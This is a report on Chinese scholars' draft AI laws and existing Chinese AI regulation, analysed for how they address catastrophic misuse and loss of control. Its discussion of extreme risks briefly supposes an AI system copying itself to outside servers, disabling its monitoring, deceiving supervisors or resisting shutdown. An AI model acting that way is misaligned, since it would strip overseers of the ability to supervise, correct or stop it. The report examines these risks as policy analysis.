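# Chinese legal scholars' draft AI laws and how they treat extreme AI risks

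## Who writes draft AI laws in China, and what counts as an extreme risk

China has no general law on artificial intelligence. Ministries and agencies regulate AI through separate rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, and courts apply older statutes on data, privacy and product quality. Since 2023, several groups of legal scholars have published full drafts of the AI law they would like the legislature to adopt. The government has promised such a law but has not published a draft of its own. The scholars' drafts have no legal force, but they set out, article by article, which AI risks leading Chinese legal scholars would write into a statute.

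Most of the harms the scholars discuss are familiar, such as discrimination, deepfakes and copyright infringement. The drafts differ more in how they treat extreme risks. These are very large and possibly irreversible harms, such as a mass-casualty attack prepared with AI or a system people can no longer stop.

### Expert drafts

An expert draft (专家建议稿) is an unofficial bill that scholars write in the hope that officials will borrow from it. Like an official bill, it has chapters, numbered articles and penalties. The best-known expert draft on AI is the Model AI Law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy. The University of Cologne's *Q&A with the creators of China's expert draft AI law*, an interview with that team, describes expert drafts as typically a first step towards legislation, but notes that legislators have relied on them to varying degrees.

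The same interview shows that people who draft these laws can work closely with government. The Model Law came out of a government-funded research project, and 20 scholars and experts released its second version on 16 April 2024. The team included people from industry, government research institutes and international bodies such as the standards organisation ISO, and its members reported "constant communication with regulatory authorities" while they wrote. They called China's existing AI rules "patches", each issued to deal with one problem, and their own text a "tailored suit". They wanted to give legislators a complete framework and show companies what rules might be coming. They also published English, French and Spanish translations to collect comments from abroad.

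The State Council, China's cabinet, put an AI law on its 2023 work plan, and the first version of the Model Law appeared in the middle of that year. The timing also matters because scholars who publish before the responsible ministry does can still influence the basic structure of a law, including whether it has a permit system, which agency runs it, and who is liable.

It is hard to measure how much of this work ends up in law, and the history of China's privacy law suggests that the process could take many years. A group led by Zhou Hanhua, also of CASS, published an expert draft of a personal information protection law in 2006. The legislature passed the Personal Information Protection Law fifteen years later, in August 2021. By then the European Union had enacted its General Data Protection Regulation, which the Chinese law resembles in many places.

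The Model Law may also have influenced a more recent document from the Supreme People's Court. The CASS team told its interviewers that, under the Model Law, people who provide certain AI code modules as open source would not be liable for damage if they had clearly disclosed the modules' functions and security risks. In September 2026 the court issued opinions on how judges should handle AI disputes. According to Mondaq's *中国最高法发布《涉人工智能纠纷案件意见》*, courts may grant a suitable exemption to those who give code modules away free and have publicly explained the modules' functions and security risks. The opinions cite statutes as their basis and no scholarly draft, so the similarity doesn't prove that the court borrowed the clause. But the similarity is close, and it suggests that a scholar's clause can reach practice without any AI law being passed.

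### What each rank of rule can do

Chinese rules come in ranks, and a lower-ranking rule may not contradict a higher one. Four ranks matter for AI.

| Rank | Who makes it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Statute (法律) | The National People's Congress (NPC) or its Standing Committee | Define crimes, authorise detention, create permits and any kind of administrative penalty |
| State Council regulation (行政法规) | The State Council | Create permits where no statute has done so; set penalties other than detention |
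| Departmental rule (部门规章) | A ministry or agency, such as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Fill in the detail of higher rules; set warnings, public criticism and limited fines; create no permits |
| Standard (标准) | Standards bodies, such as the committee TC260 | Specify technical methods and thresholds; most standards are voluntary |

China's State Council can require permits for dangerous AI even if no statute covers the matter. The Administrative Licensing Law lets it create a permit by regulation or, in urgent cases, by a simple decision. Ministries can ask a company to file (register) a system, but they cannot create a licence on their own authority.

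The Legislation Law also reserves certain subjects for statutes, including crimes and punishments, detention, and the basic rules of civil liability. It forbids a ministry to add to people's duties or its own powers without a basis in a statute or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. Where no higher rule exists, the State Council generally caps the fines a ministry may set at 100,000 yuan (about 14,000 US dollars), or 200,000 yuan for some matters of life, health and financial safety, which are negligible sums for a company that spends billions on computing.

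A law's rank therefore matters in practice for extreme risks. If a chatbot defames someone, a court can order compensation afterwards. After a catastrophe, there may be no defendant able to pay and no way to undo the damage, so a regulator would want to act beforehand by testing a model, refusing a permit or stopping a release. A ministry most needs the backing of a higher-ranking law for those powers. Zhi Zhenfeng, a law researcher at CASS, made a related point in a July 2026 interview in Legal Daily, *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (roughly, "Give prominence to encouraging innovation and supporting development"). Zhi wants China in due course to move algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment from departmental rules into higher-ranking law, to give them more authority and effect.

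The Supreme Court's opinions of September 2026 guide judges in applying existing law, with fault as the default test of liability. Greenberg Traurig's *China Newsletter* (2026) explains that the opinions are neither legislation nor a formal judicial interpretation. They create no duty to test a model before release.

### The official timetable

Two bodies plan national legislation. The State Council publishes an annual list of the bills its ministries are preparing. The NPC Standing Committee, which passes most statutes between the yearly sessions of the full congress, has its own five-year and annual plans. The first five-year plan dates to 1993 and the first annual plan to 2008, according to NPC Observer, a website that tracks the legislature.

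China was planning AI legislation before ChatGPT. A 2017 national AI development plan set 2025 as the target for a preliminary framework of AI laws, ethical norms and policies. The State Council's 2023 and 2024 plans then listed a draft AI law among the bills being prepared for the Standing Committee, but the entry was gone in 2025. Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported that the State Council now undertook to "advance legislation for the sound development of AI", which could mean one law or many.

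Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL), denied that this was a retreat. In a Legal Daily commentary translated by Geopolitechs, Zhang argued that the new wording made room for laws on data, algorithms and particular sectors alongside a general AI law, and that legislative plans are a poor guide to which laws pass. The Stamp Tax Law and the amendment of the Company Law both dropped out of annual plans but later became law. These precedents show only that a dropped item can still pass, and Zhang, who had helped write one of the expert drafts, had a stake in the question.

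Quan Heng, a Shanghai delegate to the National People's Congress, and several colleagues proposed an AI law in 2025 that would sort AI uses into prohibited, high-risk, transparency-risk and low-risk groups, much as the EU's AI Act does. In *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, Changhao counted 268 bills from delegates that year and listed the AI law among the recurring proposals on which the latest committee reports gave no meaningful update.

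Official wording on AI legislation became more supportive in 2026. In March the Standing Committee promised only to "strengthen research" on it, according to China Daily's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026). Both annual plans came out on 11 May, and the State Council's plan referred to accelerating "comprehensive" legislation (综合性立法) for the healthy development of AI. The 2025 phrase had not included the word "comprehensive". But the new wording appears only in the preface, and no AI law is among the 14 bills listed for submission to the Standing Committee or the 28 in preparation, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026).

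The Standing Committee's legislative plan for 2026, the *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), repeats the 2025 wording on AI almost exactly. The committee approved the plan in principle in December 2025 and revised it in April. According to the line quoted in Legal Daily, the parties concerned should press ahead with research and drafting, and the committee will schedule deliberation as circumstances allow. Zhi reads this as placing AI among the preparatory items, one step below the bills the committee expects to debate within the year.

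Officials have since repeated the promise. Vice Minister of Justice Wu Zeng named comprehensive AI legislation as a priority for 2026 (Global Times, 2026). At the end of July, a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, said that the legislative process for an AI law would speed up (Tang, *AI-related industries maintain over 30% growth in H1*, 2026). The fullest statement came on 3 November, when Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said that China would accelerate "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation (基础性综合性立法) (Caixin, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026). Wang called this the "four beams and eight pillars" of AI law, a stock phrase for the frame that holds up a house. Wang also promised safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

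Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, a Vietnamese report on the same briefing, gives more detail on safety. Developers and operators would have to strengthen risk management and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, while transition periods and regulatory sandboxes would ease the burden on companies. The report describes the planned standards as among the fullest guidance yet for preventing loss of control over increasingly powerful AI. This description is the report's own, not a quotation from Wang. Caixin's shorter account doesn't mention loss of control.

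Three days later the Standing Committee closed its session. It adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and the Antarctic, and ratified the agreement that sets up a World AI Cooperation Organization, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported. It passed no AI bill. Late in November the National Data Administration asked for public comment on opinions about data for AI training, which etnet's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026) summarised. AI companies would have to take reasonable measures against unlawful output, and taking them could reduce the companies' liability. The opinions are a policy paper and rank well below a statute.

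As of early December 2026, China has neither an AI law nor a published official draft of one. Ministries may well have an unpublished draft, since the Standing Committee's plan calls for drafting. The committee meets about every two months and normally reads a bill three times before it votes, so even a bill submitted this winter would probably not become law before the spring of 2027. Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether the country should hurry to pass one.

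### Extreme risks and everyday harms

An extreme risk, or catastrophic risk, is a risk of very large and possibly irreversible harm from AI. It has two main forms.

In catastrophic misuse, a person with harmful aims uses an AI system that works as designed. Someone without training in biology might use a model to help make a pathogen, or a small group might use AI agents to attack a power grid. A law can set rules for who gets access to the model, what the model must refuse to do, how well the developer must protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) from theft, and how the attacker is punished.

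Loss of control (失控, *shikong*) means that people can no longer reliably supervise, correct or stop an AI system. This can happen without a malicious user. For example, a system might copy itself to servers that its developer does not run, or disable the software that monitors it, because doing so helps it finish a task. Criminal law is of little use here because there may be no offender to prosecute. The law has to place duties on the developer or operator instead, and those duties have to apply early, while the system can still be shut down. *Shikong* is also the ordinary word for a driver losing control of a car, so a legal text that uses it is not necessarily referring to this larger risk.

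Publishing a model's weights can involve both forms of risk, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards, whether the danger comes from users or from the system itself.

Everyday harms differ from extreme risks in scale and usually in remedy. They include a hiring tool that discriminates, a chatbot that produces illegal content and a company that clones a singer's voice. Each case can be serious for the victim, and millions of cases can add up to a social problem, but a court or regulator can usually identify the injured party, order a correction and award damages. Public arguments for an AI law in China are mostly about harms of this kind. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) introduced the latest expert draft, from Zhejiang University, with questions about illustrators whose work ends up in training data, chatbots that give wrong answers and victims of face-swapped videos. When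 interviewers asked about threats, the CASS drafters talked about misinformation, discrimination and intellectual property.

The CASS team also cited a principle of its draft law that humans should "always supervise and control artificial intelligence", which is close to the idea of loss of control. But an inspector can't check compliance with a principle alone. For extreme risks, a draft needs to attach a duty to the principle, such as a test, a report, a means of shutdown, or a power to refuse permission.

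### The two meanings of *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". In the English translation of the State Council's 2026 plan, for example, it becomes "safety" in the Food Safety Law and "security" in a law on National Reserve Security.

The Supreme Court's AI opinions use *anquan* (safety or security) in at least three ways. Judges should promote the *anquan*, reliability, controllability and fairness of AI applications, meaning safety in the engineering sense. They should ask whether a defective AI product endangers the *anquan* of persons and property, which is ordinary product safety. They should also punish those who deliberately use AI to endanger national *anquan*, meaning state security, which in China can include political speech.

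Translated drafts are easy to misread because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". A duty to carry out an "*anquan* assessment" might require a company to check a model for banned political content, for leaks of personal data, or for the ability to help build a weapon. Translating the word as "safety" throughout will make a draft look more concerned with dangerous capabilities than it is, while using "security" throughout can hide a real concern with keeping AI under control. Readers can reliably tell which meaning applies only from what the clause requires someone to test, prevent or report.

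### The drafts

Most of the debate centers on four expert drafts. Zhou Hui, who led the CASS team, is an associate research fellow at the academy's Institute of Law and has called a sound legal framework a "safety valve" for AI's healthy development, according to People's Daily Online's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*. The CASS and CUPL drafts are as long as full statutes, with more than 70 articles in the second version of CASS's Model Law and 96 in the CUPL draft.

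| Draft | Who led or published it | First published | Current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASS Model Law | Team led by Zhou Hui, Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | Mid-2023 | 3.0 |
| CUPL Scholars' Draft | Group including Zhang Linghan, China University of Political Science and Law | March 2024 | March 2024 text |
| Nanjing draft ("AI Basic Law") | Legal scholars at Nanjing University | April 2026 | 1.0 |
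| Zhejiang draft | Zhejiang University's Guanghua Law School and three research institutes | October 2026 | 1.0 |

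## The binding rules already in force and the risks they cover

China already has binding rules on AI, and any of the four drafts would have to fit around them. Most are departmental rules that the CAC issued jointly with other agencies, each for one kind of online service. There are also trial measures on research ethics and one article of the Cybersecurity Law.

| Rule and start date | Trigger | Main duties | Regulators | Sanctions |
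|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic recommendation provisions, March 2022 | Using algorithms to supply information online | Let users switch off personalisation; file the algorithm and assess security if the service can sway public opinion | CAC with telecoms, police and market regulators | Warning, suspended updates, fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| Deep synthesis provisions, January 2023 | Using AI to generate or edit media in an online service | Label output, verify users' identity, assess certain tools, file | CAC with telecoms regulators and police | Suspended services; penalties under other laws |
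| Generative AI measures, August 2023 | Offering AI-generated content to the public in mainland China | Use lawful training data, control content; assess and file if the service can sway public opinion | CAC with six other national agencies | Warning, order to correct, suspension; fines only under other laws |
| AI ethics review measures, March 2026 | AI research or development that may pose ethical risks | Get a committee's approval; get a second, expert review for listed activities | Industry and science ministries, local authorities | Penalties under other laws |
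| Companion-service measures, July 2026 | Offering the public continuous emotional interaction with an AI | Assess safety, step in when a user is in danger, protect minors | CAC with four other national agencies | Warning, suspension, fine of up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if life or health suffers |
| AI article of the Cybersecurity Law, January 2026 | None for companies | None for companies | No new regulator | None of its own |

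### Recommendation feeds and synthetic media

The 2022 provisions deal mainly with the algorithms that choose what people see in news, shopping and video apps. They also cover search, generated content and the systems that assign work to delivery drivers. Providers may not design algorithms that get users addicted or unfairly charge customers different prices.

Some providers must also file their algorithms. Under the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022), they have ten working days after launch to submit the algorithm's type, its field of use and a self-assessment report. If the filing is complete, the CAC must accept it within 30 working days and publish a filing number. The provisions do not list an algorithm's danger as a ground for rejecting a complete filing.

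Regulators are supposed to grade providers by their influence on public opinion, the kind of content, the number of users, the importance of the data and how much they interfere with users' behaviour, criteria that don't include a model's capabilities.

The deep synthesis provisions followed in January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the official term for using AI to create or edit text, sound, images, video or virtual scenes, including face-swapping and voice cloning. Providers must check what users enter and what the system produces, and label output that could mislead people.

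The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), available in English in the AGORA database of AI laws, also impose duties on "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology behind someone else's app. They and the providers must assess the security of tools that edit faces or voices, and of tools that generate items or scenes that might affect national security or the public interest. App stores must check that an app has completed its assessment and filing. If regulators find a larger information-security risk, they can ask a provider to suspend new registrations or other services.

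Labelling measures in force since September 2025 added duties for platforms that spread AI-generated content. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) links the year's stricter enforcement to these labelling requirements and to new rules for particular sectors.

### The "public opinion" trigger

The filing duties for algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI apply to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" (舆论属性或者社会动员能力). The CAC and the Ministry of Public Security had already applied this phrase to social media in their 2018 provisions on security assessments. Those provisions cover forums, blogs, chat groups, short video and livestreaming, as well as any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or can mobilize people to take part in a particular activity.

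In practice the CAC has read the phrase broadly, and chatbots open to the public normally go through filing, even though a chatbot that answers one person at a time does not obviously fit the wording.

The trigger works for propaganda, rumours and online organising, where harm grows with the audience, but it is a poor guide to extreme risks. A specialised model that designs proteins or finds flaws in software might have a few hundred users and no effect on public opinion, yet be far more dangerous than a popular chatbot.

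### How a generative AI service is assessed and filed

The generative AI measures apply to those who use the technology to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that build the technology or use it themselves, as long as they "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public" (AGORA's English text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023).

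The agencies made this exception deliberately. Han Kun Law Offices' comparison of the two texts shows that the April 2023 draft had included the research and development of generative AI products for the public in its scope article. In *平衡与发展* ("Balance and development", 2023), the firm wrote that the agencies had accepted public comments on this point. The change greatly reduced the burden on developers while they were building a model and reassured companies that wanted to use generative AI internally.

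For a service that does fall under the measures, Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing if the service meets the public opinion test. The article is only one sentence long, and the CAC has built a fuller procedure on it in practice:

1. The provider tests its service, or hires an outside body to do so. The main yardstick is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. Testers sample the training data and put questions to the model from a bank of at least 2,000, which must cover 31 listed risks. At least 90% of the sampled answers have to be acceptable.
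2. The provider sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. The provincial office checks the papers, tries out the model itself and passes the case to the national CAC.
4. The national CAC carries out its own review. If it is satisfied, it issues a filing number and the service can open to the public.

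An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed goes through a lighter procedure, registration with the local office. Algorithm filing under the 2022 provisions is a separate step with its own form and number.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 applications or functions had registered, according to Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms*. App stores can remove unfiled services quickly. A leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services two weeks before the measures took effect, according to Han Kun's 2023 analysis of the filing rules. In 2025 a national campaign against AI misuse included unfiled models among its targets, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*.

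The filing therefore works much like a permit, although a ministry has no authority to create permits. Article 23 of the measures leaves room for a real permit later, because providers must obtain any permit that a statute or State Council regulation requires for a generative AI service.

The 31 risks in the standard fall into five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medical information. Zou and Zhang, researchers at universities in Sydney and Beijing, likewise say the measures are aimed at public-facing services, particularly the safety and security of content.

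Companies seem to have focused on what they are tested on. When police inspected filed models and services in 2026, they found that most operators had concentrated their security resources on reducing inappropriate answers. These operators lacked verifiable controls over model outputs and data flows, Global Times reported, and more than 200 services had not implemented the country's basic cybersecurity protection scheme. Companies that fall short on ordinary security are unlikely to be guarding well against the theft of a dangerous model.

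After release, a provider who discovers users doing something illegal with the service must warn, restrict or cut off those users, keep the records and report the case. This would apply to someone seeking help with a weapon, but only if the provider notices, and the measures don't require monitoring designed to catch such a user.

### Ethics review of AI research

The ethics measures are the only one of these AI rules to regulate research itself. The industry ministry and nine other departments adopted them on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)*, and published them at the start of April. Article 2 covers "scientific research, technological development, and other activities" in AI that "may pose ethical risks or challenges" to things such as human dignity, public order, and life and health. The article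 makes no exception for models that never reach the public.

Universities, research institutes and companies that do such work must set up an ethics committee. A project leader applies to the committee with a research plan, data sources, testing methods, a risk assessment and an emergency plan. An organisation whose committee can't handle the review may send the project to an outside service centre. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, at least five members must attend a full review, and the committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, reject it or ask for changes. The committee checks approved projects at least once a year in most cases, and can suspend or end them if the risks change.

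One of the six review criteria comes close to covering loss of control. Reviewers must ask whether a system can cope with extreme situations and interference, whether there are plans for continuous monitoring and emergencies, and whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in the basic operation of models and systems". A committee could use this criterion to demand a shutdown test for an autonomous agent, but the measures do not define a passing result. The criterion also concerns control by users, which is different from a developer's ability to stop a system that resists correction.

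Some projects need a second review by experts whom a ministry or local authority brings together. The list has three entries:

- systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications able to influence public opinion or mobilise society
- "highly autonomous automated decision-making systems" for settings with risks to safety or personal health.

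The last entry is the most relevant to extreme risks, but whether it covers a system depends on where the system will be used. It would clearly cover a system that controls a chemical plant, but might not cover a general-purpose agent that writes code in a company's own laboratory, even though that agent could also cause serious damage if it escaped supervision. The Chinese word translated here as "safety", *anquan*, also means "security", so the entry might also cover security-sensitive settings. Adding to the list would be the easiest way to bring dangerous general-purpose models under expert review, because the ministries can do it without rewriting the measures.

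The experts who conduct the second review examine whether the committee's first opinion was compliant and reasonable, but they are not required to test the model. The committee or service centre then makes the final decision based on their opinion. Under Article 26, a project may skip the second review if it already goes through a filing, registration or permit procedure that includes ethical requirements. A public chatbot may well qualify. A model for internal use has no such filing, so the second review could apply to it in full if it fits one of the three entries.

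Geopolitechs compares the ongoing checks to the regulation of pharmaceuticals or medical research. Medical research is the better comparison because most AI projects will go before a committee of the organisation running them, much as a hospital's own ethics board can approve a study. A drug company needs a public regulator's approval before it can sell a drug. The measures require steps to keep the AI committees independent, but their members may still find it hard to stop a project on which their employer has spent heavily.

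Official explanations suggest that the drafters were mostly thinking of everyday harms. In China Electronics News, the industry ministry named algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes as the growing ethical risks. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) mentioned discrimination and emotional dependence. The ethics review pilot, announced in May, starts in provincial-level regions that host national AI pilot zones, so the system is still new. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a newsletter issue from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, reported that two state-linked institutes planned supporting standards on risk assessment, review procedures and reviewers' skills. These standards could turn the question about control into a test that reviewers can apply.

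### Companion services and the Cybersecurity Law

The companion-service measures, in force since 15 July 2026, apply to AI that imitates a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide the public with continuous emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that the measures exclude customer service, work assistants, education and scientific research when these don't involve such interaction, and that they probably don't cover internal use.

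A provider must assess safety and send a report to the provincial CAC office before launch. It must do so again after a major technical change, on reaching one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, or when the service may threaten national security or the public interest. The assessment covers the handling of users in crisis, the protection of children and elderly people, and how long people use the service. If a provider discovers a major safety risk, it must act, for example by restricting functions or suspending the service.

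The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the draft of these measures as a significant expansion of Chinese AI governance, from controlling content to dealing with a wider range of social risks. The measures show that regulators can write a rule about how an AI system behaves towards people, but they are less encouraging on human control. The draft would have required a person to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user was considering suicide. AI Safety in China reported that the final text replaced this with a softer duty to intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. It judged that, to help industry, regulators had removed requirements that were hard to meet at scale.

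The Cybersecurity Law ranks above all these rules, but its AI article, Article 20, has the least immediate effect. The legislature added it on 28 October 2025, according to Mondaq's review of that year, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It says the state is to support AI research, build computing and data infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. Companies can't violate the article because it assigns every task to the state. Ministries might cite it as a statutory basis for future rules, though it doesn't specify what they may require of developers.

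The same amendment raised the law's highest fines to 10 million yuan. This matters for generative AI because the 2023 measures refer to the Cybersecurity Law for penalties. But the largest fines are for serious breaches of the law's general duties, such as protecting networks and stopping banned content. Those duties don't include testing a model for dangerous capabilities.

### Where the rules stop short of extreme risks

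The rules for online services do not apply to a model that a company uses only internally. The company can train the model, run it as an agent on its own servers and use it to build the next model without telling the CAC. General laws on networks, data and crime still apply, and so do the ethics measures if the work may pose ethical risks. But the project leader and the company's own committee will usually be the first to judge whether the work may pose such risks. No rule sets a threshold, such as an amount of computing power, above which a developer must notify a regulator.

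The rules also cover little of the training process, even for a model that will later be released to the public. Providers of generative AI must use lawful data and foundation models, respect copyright and privacy, improve the quality of their data and train the people who label it. These duties concern what goes into the model, and none requires a developer to check during training whether a new capability has appeared, or to pause if one has.

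No binding rule requires a test for weapons uplift, meaning the extra help a model gives to someone trying to make a biological, chemical or other weapon. The ban on unlawful content probably makes providers block many direct requests for such help. But content tests check whether particular answers are acceptable, so a model can pass them and still help someone get further than they could without it, perhaps through a long series of harmless-looking questions or after they remove its safeguards.

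The rules treat loss of control similarly. None requires developers to test whether a model would copy itself, deceive its supervisors or resist being switched off, though the ethics criteria come closest. TC260 warned providers about self-replication and about chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 technical document, but did not include a test for these risks.

The incident reporting rules also have a gap. Since 2025, most network operators have had to report significant cybersecurity incidents to the provincial CAC office within four hours, according to the same Mondaq review. A voluntary guide for generative AI gives examples of serious incidents, including grave violations of socialist values and large data leaks. An AI agent that broke into another company's servers would probably count as a cybersecurity incident, but one that disabled its own monitoring inside a laboratory might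 not, so a regulator might never hear about it.

### Liability after harm

The Supreme People's Court's opinions of September 2026 settle some questions about who pays when AI causes harm. Fault is the default test, and judges assess it by weighing how autonomous the system was, how foreseeable the risk was and what precautions the developer or provider took. According to the text Mondaq published, judges should also distinguish general-purpose models from specialised ones, and open models from closed ones, because these differ in how far their risks spread and how controllable they are.

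When a generative AI service produces content that harms someone's reputation or privacy, the provider becomes liable if it fails to act promptly after the victim gives notice. In a mass-casualty attack, victims could give notice only after the harm was done.

Product liability, which does not require proof of fault, covers AI only in physical form, such as a robot or a self-driving car. Chang Tsi & Partners' *China's First Judicial Rules On AI Disputes* (2026) points out that it does not cover online models. When judges decide whether a physical product was defective, they consider its compliance with national and industry standards, among other factors, according to Mondaq's *China's Supreme Court Issues Landmark Judicial Rules On AI*. Voluntary standards can therefore influence a court's decision.

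A victim of catastrophic misuse of an online model would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. That is harder when no rule required the developer to look for the dangerous capability. Chang Tsi & Partners describe one case in which a provider escaped liability because it had clearly warned users about its model's limitations.

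## The CASS Model Law: permits for listed AI activities

Under current rules, regulators have little control over a dangerous model before its public release. The CASS Model Law would require companies to get a government permit before developing or offering any type of AI on an official list, for research as well as for public services. The scheme therefore needs a basis in a statute or a State Council regulation.

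The CASS team published version 1.0 in August 2023. *Translation* (2023), from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, gives all 73 articles in Chinese and English. Version 1.1 followed on 7 September, according to Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023). Version 2.0 came out in April 2024. Legal Daily reported the release of version 3.0 on 29 March 2025, at a forum run by the China Law Society's research association for internet and information law. Version 3.0 appears to be the latest. Article numbers change between versions. For example, Article 21 covers government purchases of open-source AI in version 2.0 but training data in version 3.0.

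### How the negative list works

A negative list (负面清单) names the activities that people may not carry out freely and leaves the rest open. China already uses such lists to control which industries investors may enter. Article 23 of version 1.0 applies the idea to AI. Listed products and services need a permit, while providers of everything else only have to file. The permit procedure runs as follows:

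1. The national AI authority takes the lead in drawing up the list and updates it periodically. It must publish the first list at least six months before the law takes effect (Article 73).
2. A company applies before it starts to develop or provide anything on the list (Article 24). It must be a legal entity established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. It also needs specialists in safety and human supervision, working systems for quality management, data security and ethics review, "safe and controllable" technical safeguards, and an emergency plan suited to the risks (Article 25).
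3. The company submits evidence of all this, along with a catalogue of its technical documents, a summary of its logs and a safety assessment report (Article 26).
4. The authority makes a preliminary check within 10 working days and decides within 45 days of accepting the application. The head of the authority can approve a 10-day extension. If the authority refuses, it must explain why in writing (Article 27).
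5. The permit states how long it lasts and what it covers. The holder must apply again if a technical improvement, a new use or a new group of users changes the risks (Article 29).

The applicant supplies the safety assessment, and Article 27 doesn't require the authority to run its own tests. For a model that might help someone build a weapon, the authority could therefore base its decision on the developer's own account of what the model can do.

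Another difficulty is that a company must submit a safety assessment of a listed model before training it, so the assessment can only be a forecast based on earlier models and the training plan. Training sometimes produces abilities that the developer didn't expect. If these change the risks, Article 29 requires companies that already hold a permit to apply again. A company with an unlisted project would have to notice for itself that its model now belonged on the list and that Article 24 barred it from continuing.

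Filing is much less demanding than applying for a permit. Under Article 44, a provider of unlisted AI has ten working days after launch to submit its contact details, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a safety self-assessment. If the papers are complete, the authority must accept them within 30 working days and publish a filing number (Article 45). This gives the authority a record of what is on the market. The procedure is close to the one for recommendation algorithms under the 2022 provisions.

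For an ordinary chatbot, this filing would be less strict than current practice, in which the CAC reviews a generative AI service before it opens to the public. Article 39 may preserve the stricter practice, since it requires developers and providers to carry out safety evaluations "in accordance with relevant national regulations". The draft doesn't explain how the two procedures would work together.

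### What would go on the list

The draft sets out criteria for the list but no entries. Under Article 23, the authority must consider how important an AI product or service is to the economy and society. It must also consider the harm to national security, the public interest, individual rights or economic order if the AI were "attacked, tampered with, destroyed, or illegally acquired and utilized". The wording closely follows the test that the Data Security Law of 2021 uses to sort data by importance.

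The test suits catastrophic misuse fairly well. "Illegally acquired" would cover the theft of a model's weights, and "illegally utilized" would cover a terrorist using a model to plan an attack. The test suits loss of control badly, because a system can escape supervision without anyone attacking, stealing or misusing it. People writing a law on data had no reason to consider this case, since data can't do anything by itself. The authority could still list highly autonomous systems for their economic importance, but the criteria don't include loss of control as a reason to list them. When the drafters described version 2.0 to the University of Cologne, they added social stability and environmental protection to the interests at stake, but they still described the harm as coming from attack, tampering, destruction, theft or illegal use.

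The list also covers "products and services". A company could argue that a model it uses only in its own laboratory is neither. The law as a whole applies to research and development, so the authority could probably overcome this objection, but only by explicitly describing such models in the list.

In *Forum*, Webster and Zhou (2023) published five specialists' comments on version 1.0, and two of the specialists had doubts about the list. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which arranged the translation, called the draft "hazy" about which capabilities count as high-risk. Zhou also noted that the draft left open how the list would relate to the science ministry's ethics reviews. Mingli Shi worried more about innovation, since a long or vague list could hold back the technology the drafters wanted to protect. Both thought the scheme's success would depend on what the authority put on the list.

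Zhou Hui, who led the drafting team, later explained the choice in an essay in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* ("An AI law: necessity and feasibility") (Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). The drafters feared that a system of risk grades with unclear standards would disrupt companies' plans and raise their compliance costs. With a list, a company can look up whether it needs a permit. Zhou Hui also argued that where a question isn't ready to be settled, a law should state the principle and leave room for later detail.

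Leaving the list to an authority is reasonable for extreme risks in particular. No one drafting a statute in 2023 could have named the dangerous capabilities of 2026, and an authority can amend a list much faster than a legislature can amend a law. But the statute therefore guarantees very little. An authority could leave general-purpose models off the list entirely, perhaps under pressure from industry, and still comply with every article.

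Wang, Zhu and colleagues, whose names also appear among the drafters of version 3.0, call the Model Law a "centralized, precautionary framework" in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*. They contrast it with the more flexible tiers of the CUPL Scholars' Draft, which puts extra duties on a category called critical AI. "Precautionary" fairly describes the procedure, since permission comes before development, but how much precaution the law would bring in practice depends on which activities are listed.

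### One national AI authority

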